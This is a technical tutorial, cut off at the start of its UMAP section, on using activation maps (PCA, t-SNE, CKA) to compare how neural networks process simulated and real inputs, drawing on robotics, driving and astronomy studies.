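# Comparing a neural network's internal activations on simulated and real inputs

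## Simulation gaps and the purpose of a map of activations

Comparing a neural network's internal activations on simulated and real inputs can show whether a model built with a simulator processes real data the way it processes simulated data. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a movement command, through a series of intermediate calculations. Engineers record the activations, which are the numbers one of those calculations produces, for many simulated and many real inputs. They then plot each input as a point in two dimensions, so that inputs with similar activations tend to land close together. If the simulated and real points form separate clumps, the simulator may differ from reality in a way that affects the network's calculations. Roboticists and astronomers use such plots. A similar question arises for language models, which developers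 test in staged situations before the public uses them.

### Why models learn in simulators

Trials on robot hardware are slow, and some of them break the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot that must recover when an object starts to slip from its grasp. The robot needs to experience many slips, and a simulator can stage a thousand of them, returning to exactly the same starting state each time and changing the friction value. The simulator can also label the data automatically, since the program that draws a mug already has the mug's exact position. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), adds that simulated trials are repeatable, unlike trials on physical robots, and that repeatability is necessary for comparing algorithms fairly.

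Simulators are therefore also used for testing. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares five robot policies on matched tabletop scenes in simulation and on a real arm. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings. On the real arm, however, two of them succeeded 29 and 24 times out of 45, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.30), so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

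Astronomers use simulations because nobody can watch a galaxy assemble over billions of years, whereas a simulation records its whole history. *ERGO-ML* (2026) trains a network to infer past mergers from images of simulated galaxies, then applies it to real images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey.

### Distribution shift and the kinds of gap

All of this assumes that the inputs a network receives in use resemble the ones it received in training or testing. When they don't, there is a distribution shift. A domain is the source of an input, here the simulator or the real world. Let $P_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in each domain. There is a shift when these two distributions differ.

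This can also happen without a simulator. *OoDAnalyzer* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that learned from photographs in which every dog was dark and every cat was light. It misclassified white dogs and black cats with high confidence. The team couldn't explain the errors for several weeks, until they plotted the images and compared training and test data side by side. The training images nearest to one misclassified white dog were all of white cats.

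With a simulator, the shift has several possible sources. *Physical AI* sorts them by which ingredient of the simulation is wrong.

| Gap | What differs | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Appearance of the scene; noise, calibration and timing of the sensors | Failures under particular lighting or on particular materials |
| Dynamics | Mass, friction, contact, motor response | Overshoot, unexpected slipping or jamming |
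| Distribution | Mix of objects, layouts, starting positions and tasks | Failures concentrated on objects or layouts absent from training |
| Objective | The rule that decides what counts as success | Simulated successes that would fail in reality |

Gaps in appearance include synthetic textures, uniform lighting and unrealistic backgrounds, which *RoboRender* (2026) lists as the visible faults of raw simulation. Sensors create other gaps, since real depth cameras lose readings on shiny surfaces and simple renderers leave out lens flare. *BIFROST* (2026) describes a physics gap in a robot arm, whose simulated motors lacked the backlash (play in the gears), friction and flex of the real ones. The definition of success can also differ, as when a simulator counts a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would fall out of a real socket.

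Aljalbout and colleagues divide these gaps differently, into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. They treat actuation separately because a mismatch in the motors can dominate a robot's behaviour even when the rest of the physics is right. System design covers communication delays, safety stops that exist only on the real machine, and rewards that depend on information the real robot lacks. In astronomy, the problem appears as missing physics. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) warns that any process absent from a simulation can severely bias what a network infers from real data.

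A map of activations is more sensitive to some of these gaps than to others. Observation and distribution gaps are likely to show up because they change the inputs directly. Wrong physics shows up only once it alters what the sensors record. A wrong success rule may not show up at all, since the scoring can differ even when the inputs are identical.

The gaps also make one another worse. A small error early in a task puts the robot in a state that training never covered, where its next action is worse, so what began as a physics gap then looks like a gap in the mix of situations. *Physical AI* cites a standard result for policies that learn by copying an expert: with a per-step error probability of $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, the extra loss over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the extra loss.

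Aljalbout and colleagues also separate the reality gap, the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap,

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

where $J$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in each environment, with later rewards counting for less. The phrase "sim-to-real gap" commonly covers both. They can come apart, because a policy that is insensitive to the differences will do equally well in two quite different worlds.

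### Layers, activation vectors and maps

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the resulting list to the next layer. An input's activation vector is the list that a chosen layer produces for it. The last part of the network, the readout, turns an activation vector into an output.

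A hypothetical network has a layer of three units and receives images of a mug and a bowl, each once from the simulator and once from a real camera.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mug | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Real mug | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Simulated bowl | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Real bowl | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Units 1 and 2 vary with the object, while unit 3 is high for real images, whatever they contain. Plotting unit 1 against unit 3 gives a map with the four points near the corners of a square, with mugs on the right, bowls on the left and real images above simulated ones. This map shows a gap between the domains. Plotting unit 1 against unit 2 gives another map of the same vectors, but it shows no gap because each real image lands almost on top of its simulated partner. Actual layers have hundreds or thousands of units (512 in the image network that *BIFROST*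 plots), so a projection method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP has to compress them into two coordinates, which always loses some information.

A readout that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and labels a positive result "mug" gives scores of 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6. All four labels are correct, and the separation along unit 3 doesn't affect these scores. If the readout also subtracts unit 3, the map stays the same and the simulated mug still has a positive score, 0.6, but the real mug's score drops to −0.3 and it is labeled a bowl.

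### Why look inside the network

A network can process two images very differently even if they look alike to a person, or similarly even if they look different. Comparing the images themselves would be simpler, but it wouldn't show how the network processes them.

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) blended handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of plain digit images, into patches of colour photographs. People can still read the blended digits with little extra effort, but a network trained on the plain digits got only 57% of them right, against 99% for a network trained on the blended ones. They also compared MNIST with SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, which looks very different. The activation vectors of the two collections separated strongly in a network trained on MNIST but were much more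 intermixed in one trained on the more varied SVHN. Only the network had changed, so a comparison of pixels alone could not have predicted both results. Jaunet, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *SIM2REALVIZ*, make a similar point about robots, that the differences people notice between a simulated and a real view may not be the ones that drive a model's decisions.

Intermixed activation vectors do not guarantee high accuracy, though. The SVHN-trained network had them but classified only 59% of the MNIST digits correctly, compared with over 99% for a network trained on MNIST itself. Separation is not always a fault either. *Physical AI* describes a study of robots pushing objects in which the best policies, trained on simulated and real data together, still kept the two distinguishable, and a modest visual difference between simulated and real images helped.

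So there are three questions here, and an answer to one is not an answer to the others:

- Is there a gap? That is, do the activation vectors of the two domains really differ, or did the plotting method or the choice of inputs produce the pattern?
- Where does it lie? A separated clump has to lead back to particular inputs and then to something in the simulator that an engineer could change.
- Does it matter? The test is whether the gap makes the model perform worse on real inputs.

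### Two ways of tolerating a gap

Engineers can improve the simulator, or they can train the network to work despite the remaining differences. Two methods for this kind of training come up often in work with activation maps.

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's textures, lighting or physics during training. Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that maximise the average performance $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)]$ over many simulator settings $\xi$, whereas ordinary training uses one setting. The hope, described in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), is that with enough variety the real world will look to the network like one more variation. The paper's detector, trained only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, located real objects to within 1.5 cm. The method is still in use, for instance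 in *SimScale* (2026), which randomises lighting, textures and colours. However, *RoboRender* argues that the randomised frames are visually incoherent and still do not match real materials and lighting, and *Physical AI* notes that very wide randomisation ranges produce overcautious policies.

Adversarial domain adaptation works on the activation vectors directly. Ganin and Lempitsky attach a second, small model to the network, a domain classifier, which learns to tell from an activation vector whether the input came from the source domain (simulated, say) or the target domain (real). The layers below it then learn to do the main task well and, at the same time, to make the domain classifier fail. They minimise

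$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}},$$

where each $L$ is an error measure and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the second aim gets. The domain classifier itself trains in the ordinary direction, to reduce $L_{\text{domain}}$. A "gradient reversal layer" between the two parts makes this possible in a single training run: it passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the training signal coming back by $-\lambda$. Real images need no labels, because the task error uses only labelled source images and the domain classifier needs only to know where each image came from.

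Adversarial training directly rewards overlap between the simulated and real domains, so overlap on a map of activations afterwards suggests that the training worked as intended. It is much weaker evidence that the network now gives the right answers on real inputs.

### A short history

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2015) contains an early and influential example of the before-and-after plot. Ganin and Lempitsky used t-SNE to plot activation vectors without and with adaptation, showing source images in blue and target images in red. One pair of plots compares last-hidden-layer activations on synthetic digits, made from computer fonts, with those on the real house numbers of SVHN. With adaptation, the two colours moved much closer together and accuracy on the real numbers rose from 87% to 90%, compared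 with 92% for training on labelled real images. Ganin and Lempitsky judged the overlap in such plots by eye and observed that it corresponded strongly to accuracy on the target domain.

Dedicated tools followed around 2020. After the episode with the dogs and cats, Chen and colleagues built a tool that rearranges a t-SNE plot into a grid so that an analyst can see the images themselves. A few months later, in *A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes*, Ma, Fan and colleagues (2020) drew t-SNE plots of activation vectors, with crosses for source images and circles for target images. They also added a classifier that ranks individual units by how well they distinguish the two domains. Neither tool was specifically for simulators. Jaunet and colleagues applied the idea to robots in 2021.

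By 2025 and 2026 these plots were routine. Aljalbout and colleagues list t-SNE among the usual ways of assessing how closely simulated images resemble real ones. *BIFROST* uses it to show that features from an ordinary pretrained image network cluster by domain on a robot navigation task, and plots its own method's features for comparison. *ERGO-ML* uses UMAP to compare galaxy simulations. Among those it examines, SIMBA's images differ most from the telescope's, and EAGLE's differ by an intermediate amount. *Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series* (2025) repeats the before-and-after design with data from two sky surveys, ZTF and LSST. Activation vectors from a standard classifier form one cluster per survey, and after adversarial training the clusters appear to merge, though the paper leaves a quantitative check to future work.

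## Choosing the inputs, the model and the layer

Before plotting anything, an engineer has to decide which inputs to compare, which network to use and which of its layers to record. A poor choice can make the activations for simulated and real inputs appear far apart on the plot when the simulator has no faults, or close together when it does.

### Paired and unpaired inputs

In a paired design, every real input has a simulated partner that shows the same scene, pose or event. Virtual KITTI 2, a set of rendered driving videos, allows this for road scenes because its camera follows the path of the real KITTI recordings frame by frame. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) built 96 real-synthetic pairs from the two collections. Jaunet and colleagues paired robot camera images in the same way.

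Let $a(x)$ be the activation vector for input $x$. For pair $i$, the quantity of interest is

$$d_i = a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{sim}}).$$

The street and the parked cars affect both vectors similarly, so their contribution mostly cancels in the difference $d_i$. These differences vary less than the scenes do, so it takes fewer images to detect a small shift. An engineer can also look up the pairs with the largest differences.

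Comparing paired simulated and real inputs only works if the two scenes match. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds recorded drives through two Korean districts inside a simulator. After all the alignment steps, the boxes around the simulated vehicles still overlapped the real ones by only 60%, and their corners were off by 0.57 m on average. Some of the difference within such a pair therefore comes from misplaced cars rather than unrealistic rendering.

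Some events can't be paired. Yao, Chang and Chen (2026), in *World Translation*, give the example of a walking robot whose sensors don't record contact forces, the terrain or the movement of its load. Two trials can start with identical sensor readings and commands but turn out differently because one of these unrecorded conditions differed.

The alternative is to compare two unpaired sets or to look for approximate pairs. In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) use exact pairs where they exist. Otherwise, they draw a random subset of synthetic images for each real image and keep the closest match. This is practical, but it makes the simulator look better than it is, because its worst images are never picked. It is also circular if the matching uses the same activations as the map. Matching on labels or recorded conditions, such as the time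 of day, avoids the circularity.

### Balancing the content

Suppose that a simulator renders both day and night perfectly. An engineer takes 1,000 simulated frames, of which 80% show day and 20% night, and 1,000 real frames, half and half. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_N$ be the average activation vectors for day and night, which are the same in both domains because the rendering is perfect. The centroids (the averages of each whole set) are

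$$c_{\text{sim}} = 0.8\mu_D + 0.2\mu_N, \qquad c_{\text{real}} = 0.5\mu_D + 0.5\mu_N,$$

$$c_{\text{sim}} - c_{\text{real}} = 0.3(\mu_D - \mu_N).$$

Suppose 800 of 1,000 simulated frames show daytime scenes, but only 500 of 1,000 real frames do, and the rest show night. The centroids of the simulated and real activations would then be 30% of the day-night distance apart, even if nothing were wrong with any simulated frame. A classifier trained to tell simulated frames from real ones would also find a gap. If it labelled every day frame simulated and every night frame real, it would get 800 simulated and 500 real frames right, or 65% of the total.

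The remedy is to compare simulated day frames with real day frames and simulated night frames with real night frames, then average the two differences using the same weights for both domains. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) makes this a statistical test that compares two sets within each context and weights the contexts by how often they occur in deployment. A simpler option is to resample the simulated frames until half of them show night.

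Balancing removes information, though. If the network also trained on the 80:20 mix, the shortage of night frames is a genuine gap in the mix of situations that the balanced comparison won't show. It makes sense to draw both maps, the unbalanced one to check the mix and the balanced one to check the rendering.

Day and night are easy to label, but other differences in content between simulated and real images can be less obvious. *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021) compares frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V with Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes filmed from a car. The top of the image is more likely to show sky in the game and trees in Cityscapes. Cityscapes images also often show a star logo on the car's hood at the bottom. A classifier can use these cues to tell game frames from real ones without measuring how realistic they look.

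To address this, the paper cuts both sets into patches an eighth of the image size and keeps pairs whose labels (road, tree, car and so on) agree at more than half of the positions. After simple recolouring of the game frames, an ordinary distance between the two sets barely changed, from 41.4 to 41.3, while a distance between matched patches fell from 917 to 210. The two distances use different image networks, so the matching may not explain the whole difference between these results.

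The content of the inputs can reveal the domain even without camera images. Yao and colleagues simulated a robot arm under two sets of physics, with the second standing in for reality. They then trained a classifier to identify the domain from the arm's sensor readings and commands, without data on what happened next. It was right 79% of the time for one domain and 85% for the other. The policy reacts to the physics, so the arm gets into different positions and receives different commands. These differences are a real effect of the gap in physics, but a map of such data would separate the domains because the situations differed, rather than because the network processed the same situation in two ways.

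Real data also vary from site to site. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* (2026) reports that a cowpea flower detector's score fell from 76% to as low as 52% when its training and test images, all real, came from different sites in California. If a simulator imitates one site and the real images come from another, the map will mix differences between the sites with differences between simulated and real images.

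### How many inputs

Two small sets of activation vectors will differ by chance, and the distance between their centroids grows with the number of units in the layer. If a layer has 512 units, each with a standard deviation of 1, and two sets of $n$ inputs are drawn from the same domain, the expected squared distance between their centroids is $2 \times 512/n$. The centroids will typically be about 3.2 apart with 100 inputs per set and about 0.32 apart with 10,000, even though there is no real gap between the sets.

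The number of frames can also be misleading, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Safaei and colleagues' 96 pairs came from just three scenes, and they note that the larger sample adds statistical power but not variety. Uncertainty estimates should therefore resample whole scenes, because resampling single frames makes the result look more certain than it is.

### The network under test or a general image encoder

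Many published maps use activation vectors from a general image encoder instead of the network being studied. A general image encoder is trained on a huge collection of images to produce vectors for many purposes. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3 are common choices. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), for example, contains a t-SNE map of SigLIP2 vectors in which real and synthetic images only partly overlap. The paper treats the map as a qualitative diagnostic because the picture depends on the encoder and the projection settings.

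A map like this measures how similar that encoder's vectors for the images are. A different network has different weights, so it may ignore a texture that shifts the encoder's vectors, or depend on a detail that the encoder discards.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* passes its rendered frames through an image generator to make them look like photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a general image network's activations on two sets of images, and is zero when their averages and spreads agree. The generator cut the FID between the simulated and real frames from 101 to 13. A vehicle detector trained on real images scored 24.8 on the rendered frames, 32.0 on the generated ones and 52.2 on the real ones. So the FID fell by almost nine tenths, but the gap between the detector's scores on rendered and real frames shrank by only about a quarter. The misplaced cars account for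 some of the remaining gap.

Bartkowiak and colleagues checked how well twelve similarity measures tracked the real-data performance of models trained on 21 variants of synthetic datasets. The best measure of appearance had a correlation of 0.585 with performance, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in performance.

The result can also differ between networks that receive the same images. Safaei and colleagues tested one network that steers, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount, then compared where those changes fell in the real and synthetic images. On 60 further pairs, they correlated the resulting distance with a standard measure of how closely each synthetic image matched its rendered target. Closer matches tended to go with smaller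 distances for the drivable-area network, with a correlation of −0.41, but the correlation was close to zero for the other two networks.

General encoders are still useful for comparing several simulators before anyone has trained a model. But to find out whether a particular network processes simulated and real inputs differently, an engineer has to record that network's activations.

The network's weights and settings must stay fixed during the recording. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, can distort the comparison because in training mode it subtracts the average of whatever batch it receives. If the simulated and real images go through in separate batches, it subtracts each domain's own average and so removes part of the gap between them. In evaluation mode it uses stored averages, which are the same for both.

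### Which layer to read

Early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges, colours and fine texture, and later ones to larger structures such as wheels or faces. An early layer is therefore a good place to look for sensor noise or unrealistic textures. The last layer before the readout is the best place to look for differences that could still affect the output. If simulated and real activations separate in early layers but not in late ones, the network has probably discarded the difference.

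*Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) avoids relying on a single layer. By its definition, a synthetic input $x_s$ is faithful in its internal features if some real counterpart $x_r$ satisfies

$$D\big(F^{(\ell)}(x_s), F^{(\ell)}(x_r)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

at every selected layer $\ell$, where $F^{(\ell)}$ is the network's activation at that layer, $D$ a distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance.

The choice of inputs, model or layer can reverse a conclusion. *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (2023) compares a lane-finding network's activation maps for real images with its maps for other images, at three depths. One set of simulated images had gone through an image-translation network to make it more realistic.

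| Compared with real images | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, translated | 0.890 | 0.959 | 0.972 |
| Simulated, untranslated | 0.916 | 0.864 | 0.882 |
| Random noise | 0.726 | 0.451 | 0.496 |

The untranslated images look closer to real ones at layer 2, but the translated images look closer at layers 3 and 4. Even random noise (last row) scores 0.73 at layer 2, so a score of 0.9 there is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

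*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) notes that similar activations at a late layer don't guarantee similar outputs. A readout with large weights can magnify small differences between the activations.

### Comparing two models instead of two sets of inputs

A related kind of study compares differently trained networks layer by layer on the same inputs, and is easy to confuse with the comparison of domains. In *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023) trained three copies of YOLOv3, a 107-layer object detector, each starting with the same backbone (the part that extracts features), pretrained on real photographs. They trained one copy on real driving images and two on frames from Grand Theft Auto V. They then fed the same 200 real images to each copy and compared the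 activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of one layer in two networks, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, it asks whether images that are similar to each other in one network are also similar in the other. The value is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

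CKA between the real-trained and synthetic-trained detectors was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers, below 0.35 from layer 62 to layer 85, and between 0.05 and 0.2 at the three layers that output detections. On real images, the real-trained detector scored 0.43 and the synthetic-trained ones scored about 0.12.

There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that synthetic data mainly affect the last layers. The two synthetic-trained detectors differed only in whether the backbone could change, yet their average similarity in the final part of the network was only 0.61 to 0.65, so some of the divergence there is unrelated to real images. The shared backbone partly explains the agreement in the early layers. The team also shrank the images for this analysis to 32 × 32 pixels to save memory, although the detectors had trained at 416 × 416. Inputs of up to 128 × 128 gave similar patterns.

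Because the study compares two models on one set of inputs, it shows how training data change a network but not whether one network processes simulated and real inputs differently.

CKA could compare domains within one network if the inputs were paired, but it has the serious limitation that it can't detect a constant shift between the domains. If every real input's vector equals its simulated partner's plus the same constant, subtracting the averages removes that constant and CKA is exactly 1, even though a map of the same vectors could show two separate clumps.

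### Turning a layer's output into one vector

A layer in an image network usually produces a grid with a list of numbers at each position. A 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers per position has 25,088 numbers. An engineer can keep them all in one vector, as Ljungqvist and colleagues did, or average over the positions to get 512 numbers.

The long vector preserves location. If the simulated camera is mounted slightly too low, every object appears at a different position in the grid and the domains separate, even if the objects look perfect. Averaging removes most of that effect but lets the background strongly influence the result. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) compared whole images and found the synthetic ones far more varied than the real ones. With crops around the drones, the variety was close to that of the real data, so the backgrounds had caused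 the excess. The synthetic crops still had different features from the real ones.

Averaging over positions can also hide a difference between simulated and real activations. If a drone fills one of the 49 positions, averaging shrinks a difference there to a forty-ninth of its size. Cropping to the object or averaging only over the positions it covers keeps the difference visible.

Text raises the same problem, because a language model produces one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Software often pads short texts with blank tokens so that all inputs are the same length. If the staged texts are shorter than the real ones and the average over tokens includes the padding, the two sets will separate because of their length.

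### Scaling the units

Some units have values in the hundreds and others stay below one, so a few units can dominate every distance. The usual remedy is to subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation must come from a single reference set and be applied to both simulated and real inputs.

Scaling each domain separately erases the gap between them. In the earlier example of the mug and the bowl, unit 3 was 0.2 and 0.1 for the simulated images and 0.9 and 0.8 for the real ones. Scaled separately, both pairs become +1 and −1, and the only unit that distinguished the domains no longer does. Scaling can also exaggerate a gap, because a unit that hardly varies is divided by a very small number, which turns a trivial difference between the domains into a large one. The map is worth drawing both with and without scaling.

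### Identical preprocessing

Simulated frames often come straight from a renderer, while real ones have been through a camera, compression and resizing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) measured the effect of such steps by comparing real photographs of faces with processed copies of the same photographs. FID, which is zero for identical sets of images, rose above zero because of the processing alone.

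Resizing one copy of the images with a function that blurs properly before shrinking, and the other with one that doesn't, gave an FID of 4.3 to 7.4. Saving one copy as JPEG at quality 75, a common default, gave about 21. That is about seven times the FID between real photographs of faces and faces generated by a strong model of the time (about 3).

The size of the effect doesn't match how noticeable the change is to people. *Wuerstchen* (2023) reports an FID of 10.5 for JPEG compression at quality 70, which degrades an image only slightly, and 0.05 for a 10% reduction in brightness.

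Normalisation errors are simpler. Image networks need pixel values on a particular scale and colour channels in a particular order. If one loading script supplies values from 0 to 255 and the other from 0 to 1, or if only one swaps red and blue, the simulated and real activations will separate regardless of what the images show.

However, compression is sometimes part of a camera's normal output. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* distinguishes a gap in scene content from a gap in image formation, which covers the noise, exposure, white balance, lens shading and compression that a real camera adds and a renderer leaves out. If the deployed robot's camera compresses its frames, the simulator should imitate that compression, because the network will receive compressed frames in use. If only the archive compressed them, the engineer should go back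 to the originals or compress the real and simulated images identically.

### Checklist before drawing a map

- Pair the inputs if the scenes can be reproduced, and check how well the partners line up.
- Otherwise, match the two sets on content, and keep an unbalanced version to check the mix.
- Count independent scenes as well as frames.
- Record the network under test, with fixed weights and in evaluation mode.
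- Choose an early layer and the last one before the readout, and do so before seeing any map.
- Use the same pooling, scaling constants and preprocessing code for both domains.
- Send one set of real images through both the simulated and the real processing pipelines. The two copies should land on the same points.

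## Making the map with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

PCA reduces activation vectors to two coordinates by projecting them onto a plane. t-SNE and UMAP instead move points in two dimensions until inputs with similar vectors are close together. All three can run on the simulated and real vectors together or on the simulated vectors alone, and this choice affects which gaps can appear on the map.

### PCA

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the activation vectors, each with $D$ units. Principal component analysis has three steps.

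1. Centre the data. Compute the average vector $\bar a$ and subtract it from every $a_i$.
2. Find the directions of greatest variance. The covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(a_i-\bar a)^\top$$

is a $D \times D$ table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. Along a direction $v$ of length 1, the data have variance $v^\top C v$. The first principal component $v_1$ is the direction that makes this as large as possible, and $v_2$ is the best direction at right angles to $v_1$. They are the eigenvectors of $C$ with the two largest eigenvalues: $Cv_k = \lambda_k v_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$.

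3. Project. Input $i$ goes to the point $\big(v_1^\top(a_i-\bar a),\; v_2^\top(a_i-\bar a)\big)$.

In the earlier example of the mug and the bowl, each of the three units averages 0.5 over the four images. The first component is about $(0.69, -0.69, 0.19)$ and accounts for 68% of the variance. It mainly separates mugs from bowls. The second, about $(-0.13, 0.13, 0.98)$, is almost entirely unit 3, so it separates simulated from real images. Together they account for all the variance because units 1 and 2 always add up to 1 in this example, so the four points lie in a plane.

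In practice, the first two components may capture only a small part of a layer's variance, and the gap between the domains may lie in later components. Suppose the two domains' centroids are a distance $\delta$ apart and a share $w$ of the inputs is real. The gap then adds $w(1-w)\delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the centroids. This is $0.25\,\delta^2$ with equal numbers of real and simulated inputs, but only $0.0475\,\delta^2$, about a fifth as much, with 5% real inputs. If lighting and viewpoint cause more variance than this, they will take up the first two axes. Plotting the third to tenth components as well, and using equal numbers of inputs from each domain, can therefore help reveal the gap.

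One advantage of PCA is that it can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two groups that are far apart on a PCA map are at least that far apart in the full activation space. Overlap on the map is weaker evidence that the groups are close, since they may differ in a direction the map leaves out.

### t-SNE

PCA is good at keeping very different inputs apart, but it can misplace close neighbours when the data lie on a curved surface. Van der Maaten and Hinton try to keep neighbours together by turning distances into probabilities and looking for a map that reproduces them (*Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, 2008).

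The method first places a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width $\sigma_i$ around each vector $a_i$. The probability of drawing input $j$ as a neighbour of input $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert a_i-a_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{i|i}=0.$$

The user doesn't choose $\sigma_i$ directly. Instead, the user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours, and the program searches for the width that gives it:

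$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50. The four images of the mug and the bowl are too few for that, so this example uses a perplexity of 2. For the simulated mug, the search for $\sigma$ ends at $2\sigma^2 = 0.42$.

| Neighbour of the simulated mug | Squared distance $d^2$ | $\exp(-d^2/0.42)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
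| Real mug | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.51 | 0.297 | 0.77 |
| Simulated bowl | 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.29 | 0.046 | 0.12 |
| Real bowl | 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.36 = 1.34 | 0.041 | 0.11 |

Dividing each entry in the third column by the column's sum, 0.384, gives the probabilities. The real mug is by far the most likely neighbour, so t-SNE would tend to group these images by object. If unit 3's activation were twice as large in every image, the squared distance would be 1.98 to the real mug and 1.32 to the simulated bowl. The simulated bowl would then be the nearest neighbour, and the map would tend to group images by domain. Whether t-SNE separates the domains therefore depends on how the units are scaled and on how large the gap between domains is compared with the differences between objects.

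Next, t-SNE averages the two directions to get one number per pair:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

The width for the real mug is smaller ($2\sigma^2 = 0.29$), and the simulated mug's probability of being its neighbour is 0.67. For this pair, $p_{ij} = (0.77+0.67)/8 = 0.18$. The averaging also ensures that the values for each input add up to more than $1/(2n)$, which is half the average total per input, so even a very isolated input has a definite place on the map.

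For the map positions $y_i$, t-SNE uses a different curve, with heavier tails:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE measures similarity on the map with a heavier-tailed curve than a Gaussian because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. Inputs that are moderately far apart in the full space therefore have to go much too far apart on the map. Two points 3 units apart on the map would have a similarity of about 0.0001 before normalisation with a Gaussian, but 0.1 with the heavier-tailed curve. This lets moderately different inputs spread out without a strong force pulling them back.

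Finally, t-SNE moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(P\Vert Q) = \sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This measure penalises drawing near neighbours far apart more heavily than drawing distant inputs close together. For example, a pair of near neighbours with $p_{ij}=0.18$ and $q_{ij}=0.02$ adds 0.40 to the sum. Drawing distant inputs close together increases the sum only slightly, and only because the similarity used on that pair is no longer available for others. Small neighbourhoods on the map are therefore more trustworthy than the distances between clusters.

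The minimisation works like a system of springs. The slope of the divergence with respect to one point's position is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1},$$

and each step moves the point down this slope. A pair that is too far apart on the map ($p_{ij}>q_{ij}$) pulls together, and a pair that is too close pushes apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions near the centre and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 so that tight clusters would form early and still have room to move past one another.

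### UMAP

UMAP also tries to keep neighbours together, but it starts from a graph, a network of links between inputs. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, link each input to its $k$ nearest neighbours and give each link a weight between 0 and 1:

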